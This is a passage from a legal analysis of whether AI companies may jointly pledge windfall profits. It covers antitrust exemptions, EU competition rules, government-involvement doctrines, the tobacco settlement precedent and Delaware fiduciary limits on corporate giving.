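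A federal judge allowed the antitrust claim to proceed in 1995. Congress responded that December with the *Charitable Gift Annuity Antitrust Relief Act*, which let charities agree to use the same annuity rate. A companion statute dealt with the suit's securities claims. The plaintiffs kept litigating over whether the defendants qualified, so in 1997 Congress passed the broader *Charitable Donation Antitrust Immunity Act*. It ended the antitrust claims by exempting gift annuities, and trusts that pay someone an income before the remainder goes to charity, from federal antitrust law and similar state laws.

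Despite its title, the 1997 Act does not cover charitable donations in general. A windfall clause pays the donor no income, so it is neither an annuity nor one of these trusts. The labs might cite the episode as evidence that Congress dislikes antitrust suits against charity, but a judge is more likely to conclude that Congress knows how to exempt joint giving and has done so only for two narrow arrangements. Other statutory exemptions and the protection that comes from government involvement are separate issues.

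### The European exemption

Under EU law, an agreement that restricts competition by object or effect under Article 101(1) is still lawful if it meets four conditions in Article 101(3). It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the resulting benefit. Each restriction must be indispensable to that benefit, and the agreement must not let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. The companies must prove all four.

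A pact that does not restrict competition does not need the exemption. If Hua and Belfield are right, that includes a pact in which each lab only promises to adopt a clause. The exemption would matter for more restrictive terms, such as a common percentage of revenue.

The fair-share condition is the main obstacle. It concerns "consumers", meaning the people and businesses that use the products the agreement affects, and the European Commission reads it as requiring that they end up no worse off overall. A windfall goes to everyone, or to the people who need it most, and most of these recipients may never have paid for an AI model.

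Suppose the pact raises the price of a subscription from $20 to $22 a month, and the labs divide $264 billion equally among everyone on earth. That is the amount due under the 2020 schedule on a profit of $2,526 billion. Each person receives about $32. An ordinary subscriber pays $24 more a year and gains about $8 overall, which looks like a fair share.

This result depends on its assumptions, though. Only benefits that come from the agreement count, so if the labs would have given half as much by acting separately, the pact adds $16 per person and the subscriber loses $8. A law firm with 1,000 subscriptions pays $24,000 more and receives nothing, because the money goes only to people, not companies. Sending the money to the poorest countries first, which many people would prefer as fairer, makes this condition harder to meet because European subscribers would then get nothing.

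The labs would also have trouble meeting the other conditions. Moving money from subscribers to poor people may be just, but it does not obviously improve production or promote "economic progress". The labs would have a stronger case if they could point to something developed with the money, such as a vaccine or a safer way to train models. To show that the pact is indispensable, they would have to prove that no lab could give as much alone. They could cite the worry that investors would punish the first lab to sign, provided they can support it with more than theory.

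The EU's Court of Justice has sometimes considered public aims outside Article 101(3). In *Wouters* (2002), it upheld a Dutch bar association rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The rule restricted competition, but the Court accepted it because the association could reasonably think it necessary for the proper practice of law. Three companies that write a private pact would struggle to claim a similar regulatory role. In *European Superleague Company* (2023), the Court also ruled out this approach for agreements that restrict competition by object, which must meet the four conditions of Article 101(3).

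### Sustainability and climate agreements

Most European cases on how far benefits to people other than buyers can count have been environmental. In 1999 the European Commission allowed makers of nearly all washing machines sold in Europe to agree to stop producing the least efficient models. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. But buyers also recovered that cost through lower electricity bills, so the decision did not depend on benefits to other people.

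To improve the lives of chickens, Dutch supermarkets and poultry producers agreed to stop selling the cheapest factory-farmed chicken and replace it with chicken raised to higher standards. The Dutch competition authority surveyed shoppers and reported in 2015 that they valued the changes at 82 cents a kilogram, while the new standards would cost them €1.46. It concluded that the benefits of the plan did not compensate shoppers for the extra cost.

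The same method could help the labs. If European subscribers would pay $3 a month more to know that AI companies share their profits, a $2 price increase leaves them better off by their own judgement. But the labs would then have to explain why they need an agreement, since a lab could share its profits on its own, advertise that, and charge the extra $3 itself. Their best answer is probably that people will pay for a large collective gift but not for one company's contribution to it.

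The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on sustainability agreements and accept this kind of evidence. They define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and a living income, so a pact to fight poverty could be covered. They also treat some agreements as unlikely to raise concerns, such as those about a company's internal conduct. The four conditions still apply to any agreement that restricts competition.

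The guidelines allow companies to count "collective benefits", which go to a wider group than the buyers, if the two groups substantially overlap and the buyers' own share of the benefits makes up for their loss. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. But most Europeans who buy clothes made from sustainable cotton do not live where the cotton grows, so they miss the benefits of using less water and fertiliser there. A windfall for workers in Europe who lost their jobs to automation is somewhat like the fuel example, since many of them will have used AI. A windfall for villages without electricity is more like the cotton example, since few people there will probably have used it.

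The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Green Agreements Guidance*, also from 2023, applies conditions much like the EU's but makes an exception for agreements that combat climate change. For these, the authority will count the benefits to all UK consumers, even those who never buy the product. It justifies the exception by the scale and urgency of climate change and by the UK's binding commitments to reduce emissions. Other environmental agreements must still compensate the buyers in the affected market, and the guidance does not cover agreements with wider social aims.

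Neither set of rules therefore does much to justify a pact against poverty. The EU guidelines accept reducing poverty as a goal but require that buyers be compensated, and the UK guidance drops that requirement for climate agreements, not for poverty. Even if the UK authority extended its climate approach to AI windfalls, it would count only benefits within the UK. The UK has less than 1% of the world's people, so it would receive about $2.2 billion of a $264 billion global distribution.

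The guidance on the climate exception is mainly about emissions from companies' own goods and services, so a joint promise by the labs to run data centres on clean power would fit much better than a plan to give the whole windfall to climate projects. The authority offers informal advice on such plans and has said it does not expect to fine companies that consulted it, were open about the details, and heard no objection. In December 2023 it told the Fairtrade Foundation that it did not expect to act against a plan for British supermarkets to buy more Fairtrade bananas, coffee and cocoa on longer contracts.

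## Government involvement and antitrust exemptions

When the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' safety argument and the NCAA's educational one, it told both to take their case to Congress. Congress is the surest source of protection for a joint giving plan, but labs A, B and C could also seek protection from other parts of government. The strongest protection would be a statute ordering every lab to pay, which would leave them nothing to agree on. The weakest would be a letter from the Justice Department stating that it does not plan to sue, since others still could.

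### Laws that order or permit joint action

A statute that compels payment protects the labs best, because companies that obey the same law have not agreed with one another. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected landlords' claim that a rent-control ordinance amounted to price fixing, because the city had imposed the limits by itself and landlords did not become conspirators by complying. If Congress required every large AI company to pay the rates in the 2020 schedule, A, B and C could all pay identical percentages without any risk under section 1. They would still break the law if they agreed to add the cost to their subscription prices, because Congress would have set only the payments.

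Such a statute is more vulnerable under the Constitution than under antitrust law, particularly if it makes companies hand over something other than money. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a federal programme that made raisin growers give up part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices up. It held that the government had taken the growers' property and owed them compensation. Congress can tax profits without compensating anyone, but a company forced to hand over shares could try the same argument as the raisin growers.

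An *express exemption* lets competitors make agreements that section 1 would otherwise forbid. Courts read exemptions narrowly, so a waiver for safety talks would not cover an agreement on donations. Companies can lose their protection by departing from the exemption's terms, as the Las Vegas newspapers did when they changed their formula without the Attorney General's consent. An exemption from federal antitrust law may leave state antitrust laws in force, unless Congress overrides them too, as it did for charitable gift annuities.

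Congress can also limit antitrust liability without granting full immunity. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research and production ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of a venture are liable only for a plaintiff's actual loss, instead of three times that amount. The Act does not cover promises to give money away, but Congress could pass a similar law that does.

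Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a third kind of protection by letting the President sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors when conditions may threaten national defence. The Attorney General must first find that an arrangement less harmful to competition would not achieve the purpose. Federal officials attend the meetings and keep records. The companies then have a defence against antitrust suits over actions taken to carry out the agreement, but they must prove that they stayed within it. Each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section in August 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of protective equipment and other medical goods during the pandemic.

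The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement on how to respond to cyberattacks by AI agents might qualify. A plan to share profits with the public fits the definition much less well. The labs would have to explain how sending people money would reduce a threat to the country's defence, and why an ordinary tax would not do the same.

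### Petitioning, state policy and informal approval

Competitors may lobby the government together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had campaigned publicly for laws against long-distance lorries, partly through groups that only looked independent. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply. It extended the rule, now called the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). The doctrine covers the request and any harm that results from the government granting it. It does not cover a "sham", such as filing baseless objections only to delay a competitor's licence.

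The immunity also does not cover everything companies do for a political end. The Washington lawyers who refused new cases wanted the city to change its fees, but they achieved this by withholding a service. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed the annual meeting of a private fire-safety association, which then voted down plastic conduit by four votes. Although many local governments adopted the association's code almost automatically, the Supreme Court denied immunity because the association was a private body whose members included people with a financial interest in the result. Labs A, B and C could therefore ask Congress together for a public fund, but they could not agree to hold back their next models until Congress created one.

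Under *Pennington*, judges may admit evidence of protected lobbying if it helps to show the purpose of other conduct. The plaintiffs in the September class action, who cite Amodei's remark about a waiver, may therefore be able to use that remark at trial, even though they could not sue over the request for a waiver.

The immunity for state policy comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943). California had made raisin growers hand over most of their crop to a committee that controlled its sale. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to stop states from restricting competition. Under *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), private companies can share this immunity if the state clearly expresses a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises what the companies do. California's wine-pricing law failed the supervision requirement in that case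 because the state enforced whatever prices producers chose without reviewing them.

State officials must actually supervise a private agreement for it to be immune from federal antitrust law. In *FTC v. Ticor Title* (1992), title insurers jointly set rates and filed them with state regulators, and the rates took effect unless a regulator objected. The Supreme Court found that the power to object was not enough if nobody used it. If California authorised a giving pact, its officials would have to examine the percentage, the trigger and the recipients, and be willing to reject them. The immunity might then protect the labs, but it would not bind a court in Brussels.

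A *business review letter* is weaker than any of these. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which replies whether it currently intends to challenge it. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, and the department can change its mind. In 2015 it told the IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, that it would not challenge a new patent-licensing policy. In 2020, under different leadership, it published a supplement that criticised the policy and said people had wrongly treated the 2015 letter as an endorsement. Still, a favourable letter would make a criminal case against labs that followed their stated plan very unlikely. To request one, the labs would also have to write down their plan before acting on it.

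Companies do not gain antitrust immunity from the encouragement of officials who have no power to grant an exemption. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had jointly bought up surplus petrol argued that federal officials knew about the purchases. The Supreme Court held that the companies would have no immunity even if officials had "winked at" them.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These subjects seem fairly safe from antitrust challenge, since better audits at one company need not limit what another sells. But if the six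 had also promised to give away the same share of their profits, the President's signature would not have exempted that promise from section 1 of the Sherman Act.

### The 1998 tobacco settlement

American cigarette companies once asked Congress for an antitrust exemption as part of a plan to pay for harm to the public. Many states had sued them over the cost of treating sick smokers. In June 1997, the companies and a group of state attorneys general proposed a national settlement of $368.5 billion over 25 years. The plan, which needed legislation, would have allowed the companies to coordinate to pursue its public-health goals. FTC staff warned that an exemption could help the companies raise prices by more than was needed to cover the payments. Congress never passed the plan.

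The companies then negotiated directly with the states. In November 1998 the four largest, with about 97% of the market, signed the *Master Settlement Agreement* with 46 states. They agreed to pay an estimated $206 billion over the first 25 years and to continue paying after that, to limit their advertising, and to fund a new anti-smoking foundation, now called Truth Initiative. This is the closest precedent for a three-lab pact with government as a party, because competitors agreed on a total, a formula for dividing it and a charity to receive some of it.

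The formula split most of the money among the companies according to their sales. If the companies owe $9 billion for a year, one that sells a quarter of the cigarettes owes $2.25 billion. If it cuts its price and its share rises to 30%, it owes $2.7 billion, and its competitors together owe $450 million less. The payment works much like a tax on each packet, so every company has a reason to charge more. The two largest, Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds, raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a packet on the day of the settlement.

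Higher prices gave companies that had not signed the settlement a chance to take market share. The states responded with statutes requiring those companies to put money into escrow for every cigarette they sold, in case a state later sued them. The states had a financial motive, because the settlement let the signatories pay less if they lost too much of the market to other companies, unless a state passed and enforced such a statute. The settlement between the largest companies and the states thus led to laws that also raised their smaller competitors' costs.

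Wholesalers, importers and smokers challenged the arrangement, and the courts disagreed about why it was lawful. In *A.D. Bedell Wholesale v. Philip Morris* (2001), a Pennsylvania wholesaler claimed that the settlement had created a cartel. The Third Circuit, which also decided the MIT appeal, thought the complaint described an antitrust violation. It also held that the companies could not use the immunity for state policy, because no state supervised their prices. But it affirmed the suit's dismissal because negotiating a settlement with a state is a form of protected petitioning.

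In *Freedom Holdings v. Spitzer* (2004), cigarette importers sued New York officials over the statutes that supported the settlement. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, let the suit proceed. It saw a possible cartel without active state supervision and did not accept that the right to petition could substitute for that supervision. On this view, a company may ask a state for almost anything, but a state that grants the request must still satisfy the separate test for state policy. The importers eventually lost when, after a trial, the same court held in *Freedom Holdings v. Cuomo* (2010) that the statutes did not conflict with the Sherman Act, because each company still decided its own prices.

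In *Sanders v. Brown* (2007), the Ninth Circuit sided with the companies and the state earlier in the proceedings, affirming the dismissal of a California smoker's suit over higher prices. It agreed with the Third Circuit that the settlement was protected petitioning, and held that California's statutes did not require or authorise companies to break antitrust law. Most other appeals courts that considered such statutes also upheld them, and the Supreme Court never settled the disagreement.

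The challengers lost all three cases, which is encouraging for labs that want to pay a government jointly. But the labs would be in a weaker position than the tobacco companies if no state had a claim against them, because the Third Circuit protected the settlement of real lawsuits, a familiar way of dealing with a government. If A, B and C drafted their own pact and then asked a governor to sign it, a court might still treat it as a private agreement. The labs would also do better to base payments on each lab's own profit than to copy the tobacco formula.

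### Lobbying for a public fund, joining one, or being taxed

Three proposals from 2026 would give the public a stake in AI companies, with different degrees of government involvement. In April, an OpenAI paper proposed a *public wealth fund*, which holds company shares or other investments and pays returns to citizens. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that each leading lab give 5% of its equity. Senator Sanders's bill would impose a 50% levy, payable in stock. For a lab worth $1 trillion, 5% would be $50 billion and 50% would be $500 billion.

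OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to publish its paper. It could also lobby for a fund together with its competitors, and *Noerr* would protect them even if their reasons were selfish. They might be, because a requirement that every AI company give up 5% of its shares could hurt a start-up whose founders had already sold most of theirs, while a lab worth $1 trillion could still raise money easily. The remedy for a self-serving proposal is for Congress to reject it.

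Altman's reported idea needs more care because it specifies what his competitors should give. He is petitioning if he suggests it to a senator, but if he privately suggests to another lab's chief executive that their companies do this, he is inviting an agreement, even if a public fund would receive the shares. A court would probably judge the resulting agreement under the rule of reason, as it would an agreement to give a common percentage of profits, but neither the recipient nor the good cause would make it immune from antitrust law.

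The government could avoid much of this risk by negotiating with each lab separately, provided that the labs had no understanding with one another. The risk returns if officials tell each lab that the others will sign only if it does, which is how Toys "R" Us organised an agreement among toy makers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, the President raised the subject before some of the companies expected it. A company surprised by a proposal can more easily argue that it had not agreed on it with competitors, though it could still agree with them afterwards.

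Congress could also create a voluntary fund with the condition written into the statute. For example, labs that enrol might not have to contribute until companies with 80% of the industry's revenue have enrolled. Each lab would then have the assurance of an all-or-nothing clause without asking its competitors for a promise. It would still have to decide for itself whether to enrol, and a lab that arranged a common answer with the others would give up much of the statute's protection.

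Under a compulsory levy, no lab needs assurance that the others will contribute, because all of them must pay, including any that would never have joined a pact. This addresses the worry that investors will desert the only company that gives. However, the labs would lose control over the rate and the recipients, which many of them may consider worse than antitrust risk. A levy in stock would also face a challenge based on the raisin case. Defenders could argue that a tax remains a tax when the company pays in shares, while opponents would argue that the government wants the property itself and not its cash value. A money tax that companies could choose to pay in stock would be easier to defend.

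### The labs' request for an exemption

AI companies have requested an exemption for slowing development, not for giving away profits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that prompted the class action, Amodei (2026) proposed that leading companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination is "legally challenging, and will require government support". He also called for coordination between governments.

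He requested a narrow waiver. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, he thought governments only had to permit safety talks between competitors, not take part in them. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, protects competitors' talks only when officials are present. Permission to talk would also be much narrower than permission to agree on how fast everyone develops AI. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies made a larger request, asking both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

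Some lawmakers were receptive to an antitrust exemption before the subject became so public. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, while the bill was still being negotiated. No such exemption appears to have become law by early December. The companies have continued to press their case in Washington, and antitrust was among the subjects the labs lobbied on in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). This lobbying is lawful, even if the labs do it together.

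The administration's first public response was hostile. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies request both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that the companies wanted barriers to entry to protect them from challengers. He did not name Anthropic, said he was giving his personal opinion, and noted that the President would set AI policy. Law360's headline used the phrase "moat-digging" for the same accusation, that the leading companies want to use the law to keep competitors out.

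The tobacco settlement gives Ferguson's argument some support, since statutes meant to protect a public programme also disadvantaged companies outside it. His argument is weaker against a waiver that only lets labs exchange warnings about dangerous behaviour in their models, provided that smaller companies also receive them. It would also be weaker against an exemption for a windfall clause. Under the 2020 schedule, a company owes nothing on its first $126 billion of annual profit, so a start-up could grow for many years before it owed anything. His objection would apply much more strongly to a flat 5% of equity from every company.

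Other critics doubt that companies should design the slowdown. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. This objection is stronger than doubting Amodei's sincerity, because even an honest company might choose limits that suit its own research, and an exemption would prevent the lawsuits that could expose this.

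Supporters reply that the threat of lawsuits also deters useful cooperation. An article in Lawfare argues for legislation that would create safe harbours for responsible coordination. It adds that the FTC and the Justice Department could help without Congress by announcing that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Felstead also thinks US policy can accommodate such cooperation without giving up the main principles of competition law. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests, through several routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

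The antitrust specialists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed in November mostly wanted guidance instead of an exemption. Several suggested business review letters. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competitors. Another thought Congress might write a rule that technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies can revise or withdraw guidance more easily. That flexibility is a drawback for a windfall clause, because a lab might sign one decades before it owes anything and would want protection that a new administration could not quickly withdraw.

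One of the specialists raised a more basic problem. If the agencies excuse a loss of competition because it makes the world safer, they are doing what the Supreme Court refused to do for the engineers, and defendants with other good causes will expect the same treatment. A giving pact would be an obvious candidate. The specialist seems right about what courts can do, which gives labs that want to limit competition for the public's benefit a reason to seek a statute. Congress can openly trade competition for another public benefit, which a judge probably can't do.

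Amodei's later proposals rely more on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. If Congress imposed these duties on each company, the companies could comply without agreeing on anything, just as Berkeley's landlords did. They would need an exemption only for coordination beyond what the law required.

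An American exemption would not protect the labs in Europe. Constantin points out that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, so companies can no longer ask the European Commission to clear an agreement under Article 101(3) in advance and must judge for themselves whether it meets the conditions. A giving pact that was fully immune in California could therefore still lead to an EU fine, unless the labs kept it from affecting European sales and customers, which would be difficult for companies that sell the same models everywhere.

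### The missing collaboration guidelines

A replacement for the withdrawn collaboration guidelines could reduce some of this uncertainty, but the agencies appear not to have finished one by early December. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel what the new version should contain, several members wanted it to restore safe harbours, because a clear number makes it easier for lawyers to advise clients.

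Some panel members were most concerned about exchanges of information. One wanted the agencies to revive a 1996 health care policy, withdrawn in 2023, that lawyers had used in many other industries. That policy generally protected a survey of prices or costs if an outsider ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed, and none accounted for more than a quarter of any statistic. A shared audit by A, B and C could easily have met the first two conditions, but three labs are too few to meet the third. Any new safe harbours will need different thresholds to help an industry with so few leading companies.

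The labs would learn from new guidelines how the agencies intend to enforce the law, and judges might find the reasoning persuasive, but the guidelines would not bind the courts or stop a customer from suing. The labs could also send the Justice Department a draft pact now, without waiting for guidelines, and request a business review letter, though one member of the Chamber's November panel urged "prompt (!)" replies.

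## Whether a company may promise its profits away

Even if the Justice Department told labs A, B and C that it had no objection to their pact, each lab's directors would still have to justify it to their own stockholders, because they manage the company on the stockholders' behalf and a windfall clause would give some of its profits to others. Delaware law gives directors considerable room to do this, but less when the sums are enormous.

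### The power to donate

Courts once treated charitable gifts as beyond a company's powers, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 122* explains. Section 122 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers* now lets every Delaware corporation make donations "for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes". It also lets a company join others in any arrangement it could carry out alone, so corporate law does not bar rivals from giving together. The section's power to transact business that the board finds to be "in aid of governmental authority" might cover payments to a public wealth fund.

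Directors who have the power to give can still breach their fiduciary duty by giving too much, or for the wrong reasons. Courts worked out the limits in disputes over much smaller gifts. In *A.P. Smith Manufacturing v. Barlow* (1953), some stockholders objected to a $1,500 gift to Princeton University by a New Jersey maker of valves and fire hydrants. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the gift because companies depend on a society with strong universities. It noted that the sum was modest and that the directors were not supporting a pet charity for personal ends.

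Delaware adopted a test of reasonableness in *Theodora Holding v. Henderson* (1969). Girard Henderson had a holding company he controlled give shares worth $528,000 to a charitable foundation that was planning a camp for underprivileged boys. His former wife's company, a stockholder, sued. The judge upheld the gift, which came to just under 3% of the holding company's income that year, and called the limits on tax deductions for corporate gifts a "helpful guide" to what is reasonable. He added that, after tax savings, the gift had cost stockholders only about 15 cents on the dollar.

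*Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991) concerned a much larger gift. Occidental Petroleum had agreed to pay for a museum to house the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer. Some stockholders sued and settled, and others objected to the settlement. O'Keefe and colleagues report that one side valued the gift at 7% of Occidental's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The trial judge, who plainly disliked the museum, approved the settlement without choosing between the figures, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. The courts were reviewing only the settlement, so the case is weaker support for a 17% gift than a ruling on the gift itself would be. Still, O'Keefe and colleagues found in 2020 that no American court had struck down a corporate gift in the few modern challenges.

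Stockholders have had more success against directors who openly put other people first. In 1916, although the Ford Motor Company had plenty of cash, Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends and said he wanted to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court ordered a dividend of about $19 million. It accepted that a company may spend money on its workers' welfare, but held that it may not adopt "a general purpose and plan to benefit mankind at the expense of others". But the court let Ford build the new plant, which the Dodges had also tried to stop.

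*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) is more relevant because a Delaware court decided it. The founders of craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, wanted to protect its culture from eBay, which owned about 28% of the company. They adopted a plan that would have heavily diluted eBay's stake if eBay bought more shares. The judge struck down the plan but did not order craigslist to charge for its free advertisements. He admired the site's public-spirited approach, but held that founders who choose a for-profit company must promote its value for the stockholders.

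In both cases the reasons the directors gave did much to weaken their defense. A board that resolves to sign a windfall clause because humanity deserves the money more than its stockholders do invites comparison with Ford. It would be much safer citing recruitment, customers' trust and the risk of hostile legislation, and a record of those reasons would also help in an antitrust case. If the board's main reason is that its rivals have promised to give too, this may reassure stockholders that their company won't fall behind, but it would hurt the company in an antitrust case because it is evidence of an agreement.

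### The argument for promising early

Under the *business judgment rule*, courts defer to directors who made an informed decision in good faith and had no personal stake in it. A stockholder who challenges the decision must usually show something like gross negligence. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a windfall clause easily passes this test, because a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. The promise starts earning goodwill from employees, customers and governments immediately.

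O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the cost with a company that might earn $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume world output will be $268 trillion. Under their schedule, the company would owe $488 billion that year, and they assume it would owe the same every year afterwards. Discounting at 10% a year, they value those payments at $64.9 billion in 2019. If the company had a 1% chance of reaching that point, the expected cost would be $649 million. They compare this with the $447 million given by the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015.

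The calculation understates the cost somewhat because it multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1, the usual way to discount at 10%, gives about $1.08 billion. This difference hardly affects the argument, but the assumptions about timing and probability do. Suppose a lab now has a 5% chance of earning $2,526 billion a year from 2036. If it did, it would owe $264 billion a year. The expected cost today would be about $56 billion, which is more than 5% of the value of a lab worth $1 trillion.

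A stockholder could reasonably ask how goodwill could be worth $56 billion. The board could answer that stockholders would keep about nine-tenths of any windfall, and that the promise might help prevent a far more expensive tax. Courts do not require directors to estimate the dollar value of an intangible benefit, so an independent board that had studied the matter would probably win. Its case would be weaker if it had promised half of all future profits, or if a windfall were more likely.

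O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options on which he later made more than $5.3 billion, although investors had valued the whole company at $100 million earlier that year. The pay was wildly excessive in hindsight, but such a gain looked very unlikely in 2005. O'Keefe and colleagues call this kind of pay "incontrovertibly permissible". That became harder to maintain in 2024, when a Delaware judge cancelled options that Tesla had granted Elon Musk in 2018, by then worth about $56 billion. The judge ruled that Musk had too much influence over the directors and that the company had not told stockholders enough.

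The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's Tesla options in December 2025, partly because cancelling them would have left him unpaid for six years of work. A charity that had only waited for its money could not make that argument. But the problem at Tesla began with the directors' lack of independence, not the size of the award, and a lab can avoid that mistake. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a manager whom the recipient employs would probably lose the protection of the business judgment rule. Courts have been more lenient toward managers who only sit on a charity's board.

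A binding promise also helps the directors who eventually have to pay. If the promise is a valid contract, they are paying a debt and do not have to defend a new gift. Directors who inherit a voluntary pledge have to defend each payment as a new decision to give away money the company could keep, and the expected cost of that decision is the full amount of the payment.

### Tax limits as a guide to what is reasonable

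When the court decided *Theodora*, companies could deduct gifts of up to 5% of their taxable income. The limit is now 10%, and since the start of 2026 a company can deduct only the part of its giving that exceeds 1%. Under the 2020 schedule, a company would owe more than 10% of its profit once it earned more than about 1.9% of world output, or $2.4 trillion in 2026. It would owe $264 billion, or 10.5%, on a profit of $2.526 trillion, and 18% on a profit equal to a tenth of world output.

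A payment above the limit is not unlawful. Courts look to the tax code partly because it indicates what Congress considers a normal level of giving, and partly because a deduction makes the gift cheaper for stockholders. A company can carry the excess forward for up to five years, but this doesn't help if it exceeds the limit every year. The limit is also a poor guide for promises, because a lab that is losing money has no taxable income and so, on a strict reading, could not promise anything, however distant or unlikely the payment.

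The limit is a better guide to what the payment will cost. If the lab's taxable income equals its $2,526 billion profit, it can deduct $227 billion and save about $48 billion at the current 21% tax rate. It would lose all of this saving if it gave the money to a charitable trust that spends it abroad, but it could take the deduction if it gave to an American non-profit corporation that does so. Under most windfall proposals, much of the money would go to other countries, so a board that overlooked this distinction would have trouble claiming that it was well informed.

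### What public benefit status adds

The founders of craigslist might have done better with a public benefit corporation, which Delaware did not introduce until 2013. The balancing duty in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* covers the people a company affects and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October filing for a stock-market listing, gives the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. A promise to share profits with workers displaced by AI fits the balancing duty well, because those workers are people the company affects.

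Directors meet the duty if they inform themselves, have no personal stake in the decision, and avoid choices that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under this standard, a board could probably promise far more than 10%. It could not promise everything, because a board that makes certain its stockholders receive nothing has not balanced their interests against anyone's. Companies that are not public benefit corporations are still governed by the ordinary rules. If lab A is a public benefit corporation and lab B is not, they may sign the same pact, but lab B's directors must justify it as good for its stockholders.

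The same standard protects a board that gives nothing. A stockholder could sue over the directors giving too little, but would have to show that no sensible person would have approved the decision. The threshold for suing is 2% of the shares, which would be worth $20 billion in a private lab valued at $1 trillion. Once the lab is listed, $2 million of shares would be enough. The statute also makes damages unlikely, because a director with no conflict of interest does not breach the duty of loyalty or act in bad faith merely by striking the wrong balance, unless the charter provides otherwise.

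The intended beneficiaries cannot sue on this basis, because the balancing requirement creates no duty to them. Such a duty would be impractical. If Anthropic's directors owed an enforceable duty to humanity, anyone on earth could sue them, and the plaintiffs would make conflicting demands. But without one, the beneficiaries depend on lawsuits by stockholders, who would usually gain if the company kept the money.

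Public benefit companies must report to stockholders on their progress at least every two years, and a charter can require them to publish the report. The report would expose a broken promise but would not compel payment. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company did not consider the legal freedom to balance interests sufficient by itself, so it gave a trust the power to elect directors. The trustees have no financial stake, and the directors they elect will form a majority of the board after the listing. The trustees could replace directors who abandoned a pledge, but they could also choose directors who thought the money was better spent on research.

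A company can also give up public benefit status. In Delaware this takes an ordinary charter amendment, which the board proposes and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve. Musk's xAI, then a Nevada company, dropped similar status in 2024.

### Whether today's board can bind later ones

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law gives the board authority over a company's business and affairs, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Future directors will hold the same authority, but a promise of future profits is probably not invalid just because it restricts them. Boards routinely restrict their successors by signing thirty-year leases or borrowing money. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a chief executive's contract entitled him to a large payment if directors interfered unreasonably with his work. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors do not give up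 their authority merely because a contract limits what they can do later.

The courts have been stricter about arrangements that control the board itself. In *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), a company facing a takeover adopted a rule that barred newly elected directors, for their first six months, from removing one of its takeover defences. The Delaware Supreme Court struck the rule down because it prevented the new board from using its full authority.

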